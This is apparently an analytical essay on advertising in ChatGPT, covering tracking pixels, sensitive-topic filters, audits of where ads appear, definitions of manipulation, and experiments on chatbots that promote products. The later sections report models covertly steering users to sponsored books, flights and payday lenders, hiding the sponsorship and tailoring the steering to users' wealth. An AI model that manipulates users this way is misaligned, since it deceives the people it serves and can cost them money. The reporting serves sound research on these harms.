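To help advertisers learn whether an ad led to a sale, OpenAI supplies a "pixel", a piece of code that they add to their own sites, where the sales happen. When a user clicks an ad, the browser stores a small file called a cookie. If the user then buys something, the code reports the purchase to OpenAI, which can connect it with the ad. Advertisers can also report sales through a second tool, the Conversions API.

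The pixel can record new sales leads, orders and subscriptions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. AI Beat (2026) found in April that clicking an ad wrote the cookie whether or not the user had agreed to tracking, so users could avoid it only by not clicking. OpenAI has since expanded its measurement tools and added outside measurement partners, as it announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

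Advertisers send OpenAI information about what people do after they leave ChatGPT, and OpenAI uses it to measure and improve campaigns. The public debate has mostly been about OpenAI passing information to advertisers. OpenAI's help page for users lists their reactions to ads among the signals for choosing later ones but does not mention purchases, so it is unclear whether buying a mattress affects the ads that person sees next.

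Advertisers get totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions. OpenAI says it never gives them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses, precise locations or IP addresses. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only the messages the user sends it.

Even if OpenAI keeps chats from advertisers, an advertiser can still infer something about a chat from a click. OpenAI lets advertisers add labels to their links to show which ad brought a visitor. Suppose a law firm runs one ad with the hint "people considering divorce" and another with the hint "people buying a house", each with its own label. When somebody clicks the first ad and fills in a contact form, the firm has a name and a fair guess at what that person was discussing. The guess could be wrong, since hints do not guarantee a match. This example is an inference from how the tools work, and nobody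 has reported an advertiser doing it.

### Chats that should carry no ads

OpenAI has a rule against ads near personal health, mental health or politics. To enforce it, OpenAI must have software read each chat, including the sensitive ones, and decide what it is about.

Chats are harder to sort by topic than searches. A search for a drug's side effects is clearly medical, but a chat may begin with a recipe and turn into a discussion of an eating disorder. AdExchanger makes the same comparison and notes how personal chatbot conversations often are. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a model could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of highly personal questions.

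*How People Use ChatGPT* showed that models can sort messages by topic quite well, but at this scale even a good filter misses many of them. Users sent roughly 0.9 billion health messages a week in mid-2025. A hypothetical filter that caught 99% of those would still miss about 9 million a week. Many of the missed messages would carry no ad anyway, because they came from paying users or for some other reason.

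The rule refers to "personal" health, so an ad could presumably appear next to a general question about vitamins. Health companies may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Evertune, which counts ads in chatbots, quotes a policy against "health-related products that exploit body-image concerns, distress, or other vulnerabilities". This policy restricts what an ad may promote as well as where it may appear, so it comes closer to addressing Hitzig's worry than the placement rule does.

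The protections described on the help page explicitly cover medical fears, but not relationships or religious beliefs, which Hitzig also listed among the things users confide. OpenAI's page for advertisers uses the broader phrase "sensitive user contexts", so the filter may cover more than the three topics named on the help page, but users cannot count on that.

Indirect signs are even harder to filter. Someone may ask about blackout curtains one day and how to get through a meeting on four hours' sleep the next, without ever describing a health problem. A filter that looks for health topics might let both messages through, yet a model can combine such small clues, as the research on inferred traits showed.

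The rule also covers only where ads appear. OpenAI's help page does not explain whether a chat that is too sensitive to carry an ad can still be used to choose one for a later conversation on another subject. This may be the most important gap in the published rules for Hitzig's argument, because she objects to what the company does with its archive of conversations. If past chats about health do count, the rule spares people from seeing an ad at a bad moment but still allows later ads to be based on what they said then.

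### Where ads have turned up

The search-marketing company SE Ranking ran commercial prompts through ChatGPT and recorded the ads. According to Search Engine Land, ads appeared on about 26% of all the prompts and 28.69% of the healthcare prompts. In AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of Google's search, ads appeared on 2.64% of healthcare prompts.

That result casts doubt on OpenAI's filter but does not prove a breach, because a commercial prompt about healthcare might ask for the best electric toothbrush or compare insurance plans without involving anyone's personal health. It does show that OpenAI and Google draw the line in very different places. Evertune found ads in about 13% of responses, with fewer than half as many on pharmaceutical topics as on subjects such as cars, hotels and banking. The two results are compatible if OpenAI restricts ads more tightly on medicines than on the rest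 of healthcare.

About one in seven ads in SE Ranking's test had no connection to the prompt, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. The share was above half for prompts about relationships and for prompts about news and politics. So ads did appear in a category that includes politics, though that category also includes news, which OpenAI's rule does not mention.

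An ad unrelated to the conversation probably appears because few advertisers want to be shown beside a question about a failing relationship, so the system fills the space with whatever ad is available. The system could instead be using other information about the user, but that seems less likely. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI signed deals with two advertising-technology companies in November to fill unused ad space. Ads that are unrelated to the conversation this often are some way from the finely tuned persuasion that Hitzig fears, at least for now.

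SE Ranking's figures are more reassuring about whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. Only 3.63% of advertisers also appeared as a source in the answer above their ad, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. Advertisers' brands were mentioned in 4.44% of the answers. Buying an ad does not seem to make ChatGPT mention the advertiser, although a stricter test would compare answers to the same prompt with and without the ad.

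An August 2026 study by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa examined who sees ads on ChatGPT. They ran a "sock puppet audit", creating simulated users and recording what each one saw. Across 91 accounts, simulated lower-income users were more likely to see ads, and most of the ads were for consumer goods. Communicate Online describes the study in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, and Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) later wrote about it for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

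That pattern could arise because the system detects signs of income. It could also arise without any such inference, if people on tight budgets ask more about cheap products and more companies advertise those products. Researchers could use the same method to test the sensitive-topic filter. They could set up simulated users to talk about an illness or a bereavement, count the ads in those chats, and then check whether the ads in later, harmless chats had changed.

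### A divorce, poor sleep and a mattress

For example, a woman in Chicago on the free plan might discuss her divorce with ChatGPT in September and several weeks of poor sleep in October. In November, she might start a new chat and ask which mattress to buy for under $900.

If she has turned personalisation off, the system chooses an ad using only the new chat, her general location and language, and what advertisers have supplied, according to OpenAI's documents. It does not use her divorce or poor sleep unless she mentions them again. If she writes that she needs a mattress because she has slept badly since her divorce, both facts become part of the current chat, and her settings no longer prevent the system from using them. Her remark about sleep might trigger the health exclusion, so that she sees no ad, or the system might treat the whole message as shopping, but both possibilities are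 conjecture.

With personalisation on but past chats off, the system can also use her history with ads. If she clicked an ad for one-bedroom flats in October, OpenAI's documents allow the system to use that click. Whether it would connect the click with a separation is conjecture, but if it did, her divorce would still influence which ads she sees, even though she had tried to exclude her old chats.

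With both switches on, the documents allow the system to use "select signals" from her past chats and memories. They don't specify which signals, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether her divorce would be among them. Mobile Dev Memo's analysis of chatbot advertising suggests that such a system could use the conversation to choose the general category, here mattresses, and data about the user's behaviour to rank the ads within it.

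In the invented auction, suppose the furniture chain is advertising a bed and mattress for people who have just moved into a place of their own, and the system raises that ad's relevance from 0.50 to 0.95 because of the September chats. The ad's score becomes 3.00 × 0.95 = 2.85, just ahead of the budget shop's 2.80, and the chain pays 2.80 / 0.95, or about $2.95, for a click. She sees an ordinary ad for a bed, which she may well need. No advertiser has changed its bid, and the chain knows nothing about her marriage.

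The chain could also write a headline about loneliness and add the hint "people going through a separation". OpenAI might reject such an ad, but the ban Evertune quotes on exploiting distress applies to health-related products, which may not include mattresses.

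## When an advertisement counts as manipulation

The woman in Chicago might see an ad for a bed partly because of her divorce, and the ad might be useful to her. Whether it also manipulates her depends on the definition of manipulation, which Hitzig doesn't give. The definitions scholars have proposed differ most on the kind of ad that worries Hitzig.

Three versions of the mattress ad show where they disagree. In the plain version, the woman asks which mattress to buy and sees a labelled mattress ad below the answer. The timed version has the same wording and label, but the system has inferred from her past chats that she is exhausted and lonely, and shows her the ad on the night when she is least likely to resist. In the hidden version, ChatGPT recommends the mattress in the answer itself because the manufacturer has paid for the mention.

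Shortly before the ads launched, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raised the possibility that a chatbot might recommend an airline or hotel because the company pays for every mention. OpenAI's rule of answer independence forbids this. Its published rules don't clearly forbid timing ads to a user's distress, though nobody has shown that OpenAI does so.

### Hidden influence

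Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. An ad that plays on someone's loneliness does neither. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) quotes them as saying that it influences people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. A manipulator typically does this by exploiting a weakness in how people make decisions, such as a habit of buying on impulse when tired.

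On this account, the plain ad is not manipulation, because the woman can see that it is an ad and can guess that her question prompted it. The hidden recommendation is manipulation, because she takes it for ChatGPT's own judgement. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that users would probably miss that such a recommendation is an ad.

The timed ad is harder to classify. The shopper knows someone wants to sell her a mattress, but not why the ad has appeared tonight. A critic could object that this reasoning would make most online ads manipulative, since few people know how any online ad reached them. Cox thinks most ChatGPT users probably don't know that advertisers can target them by email address or phone number. One reply is that people don't need the details as long as their rough assumptions are right. The shopper will assume she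 sees the ad because she is shopping for a mattress. If she sees it because she is lonely, she is wrong about something that matters, and she has no reason to be on her guard.

Some manipulation is open, however. Guilt trips and nagging work even when the target knows what is happening. Suppose OpenAI added the line "You are seeing this tonight because you seem lonely" to the timed ad. The influence would no longer be hidden, but the ad would still exploit the same weakness, and some people would give in.

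### Influence that leads to mistakes

Other philosophers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts reason. If bypassing reason means cutting out thought altogether, the definition covers only things like the subliminal messages that supposedly made people drink Coke without deciding to, and none of the three mattress cases would count. If any appeal to feeling counts, the definition also covers graphic warnings about smoking, smart clothes at a job interview, and a plain ad with a picture of somebody sleeping well.

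Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, avoids both problems. He argues that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, such as believing something false, feeling an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or acting against their own better judgement.

The plain ad causes no mistake if it is accurate. The hidden recommendation causes one even if the mattress is excellent, because the woman believes that nobody paid for the advice. The same timed ad, with the same label and data, could cause a mistake in one case and not in another. If she had planned to spend $600 and on a bad night buys an $850 mattress because the ad promises comfort, she has acted against her own judgement. But if her old mattress is one of the reasons she sleeps badly, her tiredness is a good reason to buy a new one, and the ad has reached her at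 a useful time.

An ad system that learns from purchases could end up targeting people on bad nights because ads sell better then, even if nobody at OpenAI planned it. Michael Klenk (2022) argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether his method gives people good reasons to do what he wants. By that standard, a company that optimises ads for sales and never asks why people buy may be manipulating them. Much ordinary marketing might also count as manipulation, which could mean either that the definition is too broad or that such marketing is manipulative.

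### Firms that profit from lapses

Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, approached the subject from consumer law. He built on the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who coined the term "market manipulation" in 1999 for the way companies exploit the limits of consumers' thinking. For example, people see a price of $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. That price is the same for every customer, but Calo worried about firms that find out when a particular person is vulnerable and reach her at that moment. A good salesman can do this with one customer at a time, while mass advertising reaches millions with a single message. Calo expected software to let firms target individuals on the scale of mass advertising.

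Calo also described how such manipulation might work. A firm would model what customers would do if they acted in their own interest, then search millions of transactions for occasions when they did something else. When the same circumstances recurred, the firm would make its offer. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, for example, the firm could profit without knowing why. Calo conceded that modelling rational choice for each person is probably infeasible, but a firm could instead look for profitable departures from someone's usual behaviour.

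Calo distinguished between finding the right ad for a person and finding the right pitch. To sell the same toothpaste, an advertiser might tell a shopper who follows the crowd that it is a best seller, and tell one who hates to miss out that supplies are limited. In 2014 he thought online advertising was still mainly about finding the right ad. MediaPost reported that OpenAI's software can now rewrite headlines to make them more relevant. In principle, it could also vary the pitch from person to person, but there is no evidence that it tailors headlines to people's weaknesses.

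Calo wanted the law to intervene only where a firm's interests clearly diverge from its customers' interests, because firms also have good reasons to please their customers. In his example, a firm raises the price of flowers because it knows the buyer has just fought with her spouse. He also counted the suspicion of being watched as a harm in itself. For example, someone who posts about a parent's death can't know whether a tearful father-and-son ad a month later is a coincidence.

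The three accounts apply to the three mattress cases as follows:

| Account | Plain ad | Timed ad | Hidden recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes, unless she can easily find out why she is seeing it now | Yes |
| Induced mistake (Noggle) | No, if accurate | Only if it leads her to choose badly | Yes |
| Digital market manipulation (Calo) | Probably not | Yes, if the sale depends on her lapse | Only if personalised; otherwise closer to ordinary deception |

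The plain ad isn't clearly manipulative under any of the accounts, and OpenAI already forbids the hidden recommendation. Hitzig's warning about the archive therefore depends on ads like the timed one. Whether such an ad is manipulative usually depends on facts about the buyer that a definition can't supply.

### A model of when data hurts the buyer

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, used a mathematical model to work out when a platform's data leave its users worse off. They call a change in a user's behaviour manipulation only if it harms the user. Most philosophers think people can also be manipulated for their own good.

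In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad, and she learns which by using it. A good product never disappoints her, while a bad one eventually does unless it is "glossy", meaning that an attractive feature hides its faults for a time. The paper's examples include mobile games with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins.

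The platform has one advantage over the user because it can tell from the behaviour of similar people which products will be glossy for her. She knows that glossy products exist and revises her opinions sensibly as she goes along. But she doesn't realise that the platform can identify them, so she never asks why it has offered her this product and can't correct for being steered towards it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a woman who sleeps badly can subscribe to one of two sleep apps for four months. A good app is worth $30 a month to her and a bad one is worth nothing. Each app has a 50% chance of being good, and half of bad apps are glossy. As in the model, the platform charges what she expects the app to be worth, so the first month costs $15. A bad app without gloss disappoints her within that month, and she gives up on sleep apps.

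From its data, the platform knows two facts that she doesn't. One of the apps is glossy, and therefore bad. The other isn't glossy, which raises its chance of being good from one-half to two-thirds.

If gloss lasts all four months, an app that survives the first month is either good or glossy. She puts the chance that it is good at two-thirds, and the price rises to $20. If gloss fades within the first month, every bad app disappoints her by the end of that month, so an app that survives must be good, and the price rises to $30.

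| How long gloss lasts | App the platform offers | Platform's expected income | User's expected gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four months | Glossy | $75 | −$75 |
| All four months | The other | $55 | +$25 |
| Less than a month | Glossy | $15 | −$15 |
| Less than a month | The other | $75 | +$5 |

When gloss lasts, the platform earns most by selling her the worthless app, which brings in $15 and then $20 a month for three months. The better app earns it less because she has a one-in-three chance of cancelling after the first month. When gloss fades quickly, the worthless app brings in only one payment, so the platform offers the better one. Without the data, the platform couldn't tell the apps apart and she would have an even chance of getting either, so the data hurt her when gloss lasts and help her when it fades.

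If she were willing to try the second app after a disappointment, the difference in income when gloss lasts would shrink to less than $2, but the platform would still choose the glossy app. A choice that earns the platform slightly more can therefore leave the user much worse off.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better data raise both the platform's profits and the user's welfare if a product's gloss, its misleading initial appeal, fades fast enough. If the gloss lasts long enough, profits still rise but her welfare falls. Growing advertising income at OpenAI therefore would not show whether users were better or worse off. Under some further conditions, a wider choice of products increases the harm, because the platform is more likely to find a glossy one.

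The model fits ChatGPT only loosely. In the model, the platform sets the product's price and keeps the money, while OpenAI sells space to advertisers who set their own prices. The model's platform also learns from people who resemble the user, not from anything she has confided, though an archive of her chats would show more exactly whom she resembles. Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the work, comes closer to Hitzig's worry because it includes consumers' own biases among the things that can make a product seem better than it is. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi gives the example of impulse buying, which he says platforms can predict and may use for gain. Loneliness that makes an $850 mattress look like a comfort would fit that description. The duration of the effect would matter a good deal, and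 a long trial period with free returns would protect the user better than a label.

### The case for better-informed advertising

A defender of advertising could accept the model and still think Hitzig has the balance wrong. Ads tell people about things they want but didn't know existed, and save them hours of comparing. A system can do this better when it knows more about the person. If the woman's chats mention a third-floor flat, a bad back and a budget of $900, the system can show her a suitable mattress from a shop that will carry it upstairs. Without those chats, it is more likely to show her ads for things she can't use.

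An ad can also help someone by reaching them while they are distressed, because distress and need often occur together. People look for mattresses when they sleep badly and for debt advice when they can't pay their bills. An ad held back until they felt better would be of little use to them.

The label also gives her some protection. Once she knows a seller has paid for the space, she can discount its claims, read reviews or share the ad with ChatGPT and ask about it. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly note that if users in their model understood what the platform could infer, they might treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not then use its extra information.

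Some scholars have also long doubted that advertising is very powerful. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that it very rarely manipulates its audience. In 1997 Michael Phillips drew on a large body of evidence to argue that critics vastly overestimate its influence. Both wrote before personalised online ads or chatbots existed. According to Schneier on Security, AI is likely to be more persuasive than static content because it can respond to a person's particular doubts. That reasoning applies better to sponsored conversations than to the ads ChatGPT mostly shows, which appear in a box below an answer.

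This is a convincing defence of the plain ad and of many timed ones. It fails for the hidden recommendation, since nobody can discount a payment they don't know about. It also relies too much on the label. The woman learns from the word "sponsored" that a seller has paid, but not whether the system chose the ad because of her budget or her loneliness, and she would need to be much warier in the second case. The suspicious user in the model can at least tell when an offer is unexpected, whereas a ChatGPT user sees only the winning ad and has no alternatives to compare it with.

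### Whether the tools are missing

Hitzig's remark that we lack the tools to understand such manipulation is too strong if she means conceptual tools. Calo described a mechanism in 2014, Acemoglu and colleagues worked out when something similar would do harm, and philosophers have offered several usable definitions. Her remark is much closer to the truth about tools for measuring manipulation, at least for anyone outside OpenAI.

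A researcher would first have to find out whether the archive of past chats changed the ads people saw, and whether those ads changed what they bought. OpenAI could test both by randomly dividing users into two groups, then choosing ads for one group using their past chats and for the other using only the current conversation.

It is harder to tell whether the extra purchases were mistakes, but returns and cancellations would give some indication. Suppose 200 people in the group without the archive buy a mattress and 20 return it, while in an equally large group with the archive 300 buy one and 60 return it. The archive has led to 100 extra sales and 40 extra returns, so about 40% of the extra buyers changed their minds, compared with 10% of the others. If there had been only 10 extra returns, the extra buyers would seem to be just as satisfied as the others. A high rate of returns only among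 people who had recently written about distress would be strong evidence for Hitzig's view.

Counting returns would miss many buyers who regret the purchase, because sending back a mattress is a nuisance. Researchers could also ask buyers a few weeks later whether they would make the same choice again, and whether they objected once they learned why they had seen the ad. Calo uses a similar standard when he writes of persuasion that a consumer would find objectionable if she were aware of it.

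The information needed to detect manipulation is split among OpenAI, shops and buyers. OpenAI has the chats and its records of how it chose the ads, and it learns about some purchases through advertisers' tracking code. Shops know who returned a mattress, but only buyers know whether they regret keeping one. Outsiders can gather some of the evidence. The audit that Friedler and colleagues described used simulated users to find out who sees ads, but simulated users don't have real sleep problems or regret their purchases. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights has called for regular independent audits of AI advertising systems. To detect manipulation, auditors would need to see how the system chose each ad as well as the ad itself.

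Hitzig's claim could be proved by one well-documented case but not disproved by any number of harmless ads. Researchers can still test what it depends on by checking whether a model can recognise distress from ordinary chats, whether distressed people buy more things they later regret, and whether they still do so when the ad is labelled. If large trials repeatedly found that any one of these was false, ads timed to users' distress would pose little danger. If all three were true, the danger would be real even if nobody had yet caught a company exploiting it.

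## Experiments on chatbots that promote products

In several experiments, people chose a sponsored product much more often when a chatbot argued for it in its own answers, and most didn't notice the steering. But these experiments mostly tested hidden recommendations, which OpenAI's rules forbid, and few used anything like a real archive of intimate chats. There is much less evidence on the kind of ad that Hitzig's warning depends on, which is labelled, appears below the answer, and is chosen using a person's past conversations.

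### Choosing an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, priced at $7.40 on average, and chose one to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to count as sponsored, without telling anyone, so a person unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

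One group used an ordinary search engine that put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got five books that fitted the request, one of them sponsored. For one of these groups, it listed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. For the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of the three had no further conditions, another got a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, and for the third the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing.

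| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
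| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The detection score is a group average. Each person's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Using the neutral chatbot instead of the search engine made little difference, a gap of 4.4 points that could be due to chance. Telling the same chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ reliably in how persuasive they were.

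The models praised the sponsored books and talked down the others. When unrestricted, they attached caveats or warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave the others perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two behaviors predicted people's choices better than anything the models did to promote the sponsored book. Demonstrably false praise was rare, so a rule against false claims would have prevented little of the steering.

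It is less clear that the steering hurt anyone. After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, since in every group more than 60% gave up a book that cost several dollars for a single dollar. The sponsored book was also a random pick from a handful that already fitted the request, so being steered towards it cost the reader very little. A poor mattress at $850 would cost a good deal more. (A logistical problem later forced the researchers to pay people the price of their book instead of sending it, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

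The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. In the three groups that had faced active persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. This second choice comes close to testing Calo's standard, which is whether a consumer would object to the persuasion if she knew about it. Some did object, but most who had kept their book still wanted it.

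### What a "Sponsored" label changes

With the label and the warning, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference could be due to chance, and the two groups were recruited in different months, January and February. Labels could still be useful, because the published margins of error are compatible with a fall of as much as 12 points, but even that would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search engine.

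The label roughly doubled the detection score, so it made people more aware of the promotion, but it did not change their choices much. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" but did not connect it with how the chatbot was arguing. A model occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

People may also miss a label altogether. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked products into its answers. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the answer.

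About half of those who had the link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Most people in the groups with ads did notice products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One person who was writing a story thought a mention of Marvel was simply relevant. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models in the study, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. People who had the label trusted the chatbot less. Once the researchers raised the idea of ads inside answers, many participants called it manipulative.

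These groups had only about 30 people each, and the study measured opinions, not purchases. It supports the warning from two of the researchers, Tang and Shin, that people would probably miss an ad inside an answer. But it doesn't show that half of ChatGPT's users overlook its ads, because a faint link in the corner of an answer is much easier to miss than a separate box.

AI agents, which can shop on a user's behalf, seem to respond more strongly to ad labels than people do. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made an agent less likely to pick an item. But the label can only have this effect if the agent receives it. Pouryousef and colleagues found 6,499 ads in the results returned by outside tools that agents can use, such as a shop's search function, and only 9.3% of those ads carried an explicit sponsored label.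 Such ads are still uncommon, and the researchers found evidence of them on only 0.57% of the 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers they checked. The ads do show, though, how paid content could reach a chatbot's answer even if the chatbot's owner had sold no ads.

### Which models favour the sponsor

The book experiment told its chatbots to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) only suggested that models favour certain airlines. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to offer, a sponsored one and another at roughly half the price.

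Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. In another test, the user had already decided to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and in 89% of those cases it did not mention the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it left out the sponsorship in 98% of the cases where it brought up the alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in this test.

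The models also treated users differently according to how well off they seemed. Details in the request, such as the user's occupation, let a model guess this. On average, the models recommended the dearer flight to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. To separate the possible reasons, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to their choices:

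log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − dear price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × dear price

Here α is a model's starting tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Dividing by wealth makes the same price gap matter less to a richer person. A gap of $750 counts as 0.15 for someone with $5,000 and less than 0.004 for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the user's cost, but less consistently to the commission.

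Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, in *Just Ask for a Table*. The model recommended the more expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

This supports part of Hitzig's argument, because a detail that a model was given or inferred about a user affected whether it steered that user to a worse deal. In most cases, the models were more likely to offer the cheaper flight to poorer users. But some models favored wealthier users. When the user had already chosen another airline, Llama 4 Maverick was more likely to bring up the sponsored flight with disadvantaged users than with privileged ones.

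Users in financial trouble got much less protection. In a further test, the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and GPT-5.1 recommended one in 71% of trials. Maier and colleagues told twelve models to promote payday lenders to a user who described money problems. The two from OpenAI, both older than GPT-5.1, did so in all 200 trials, and the other ten in 958 out of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of the lenders, including warnings against them, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to exploiting distress, and it did not require an archive of past conversations because the user had just described the problem.

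Maier and colleagues also asked what users could do to protect themselves. They tested ten openly available models and two of the OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had used, adding a short request to the user's message:

| What the user added | Dearer flight recommended, ten open models | Dearer flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
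| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table almost eliminated the problem, but the request also told the model to choose on price. Price may be enough to decide between two similar flights, whereas someone buying a mattress for a bad back also cares about comfort and durability, and a model told to favour a sponsor could still use those to promote the sponsor's product. The user must also suspect bias in the first place. In the book experiment, only 14.6% of the people whose chatbot hid its persuasion reported any.

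The exact percentages in this kind of study are somewhat uncertain. Maier and colleagues had three AI models score the same replies from the ten open models, and the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the scorer. The effect of the table request barely changed between scorers. Neither flight study involved real buyers, so on their own they show only what a chatbot would recommend, but the book experiment gives good reason to think that many people would follow the advice.

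### Covert argument in everyday use

When someone asks for a book or a flight, a chatbot has an obvious chance to promote one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

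For the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by one group was instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without that instruction, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The researchers expressed the results as votes in an imagined ballot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a scale combining three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

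The chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. When the chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest, which suggests that having more of these brief exchanges did not help.

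Users of the chatbot that promoted products were also slightly more likely than others to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that quietly slanted its chatbot's answers could therefore lose customers, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its rule of answer independence.

The experiment was about politics, though, and shopping is different. An advertiser selling mattresses can wait until a user asks about one, rather than steer the conversation towards them. Questions about products made up 2.1% of ChatGPT messages, so the average user in mid-2025 would have asked about 28 of them a year. An ad also needs to work only once, on the day the person buys. When Velez and colleagues looked at people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opportunity for covert persuasion in the 24 hours before the final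 survey, the covert effect was nearly three times as large as in the whole sample. This was not a randomised comparison, but it suggests that a short-lived effect could be strong enough to sell a product that day even if it is too weak to change a vote months later.

On the other hand, agreeing with a policy in a survey costs nothing. Someone about to spend $850 has more reason to think twice.

### Whether personal data makes a pitch stronger

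The chatbots in the book experiment had no archive of users' past conversations, but they still persuaded most people to choose a sponsored book. AI models are already good at persuasion without personal data. Schneier on Security cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials that found them as persuasive as people, and a later analysis of eight studies that found no significant overall difference between the two. Hitzig's argument depends on the more specific claim that knowing a person's history makes chatbots more persuasive.

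Some evidence suggests that tailoring ads to people's personalities increases sales. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported on Facebook ads worded to suit personalities they had inferred from people's likes on the site. Ads that matched a person's personality brought up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software decides who sees each ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Few people buy anything after seeing an online ad, so even a 50% increase can mean few extra sales.

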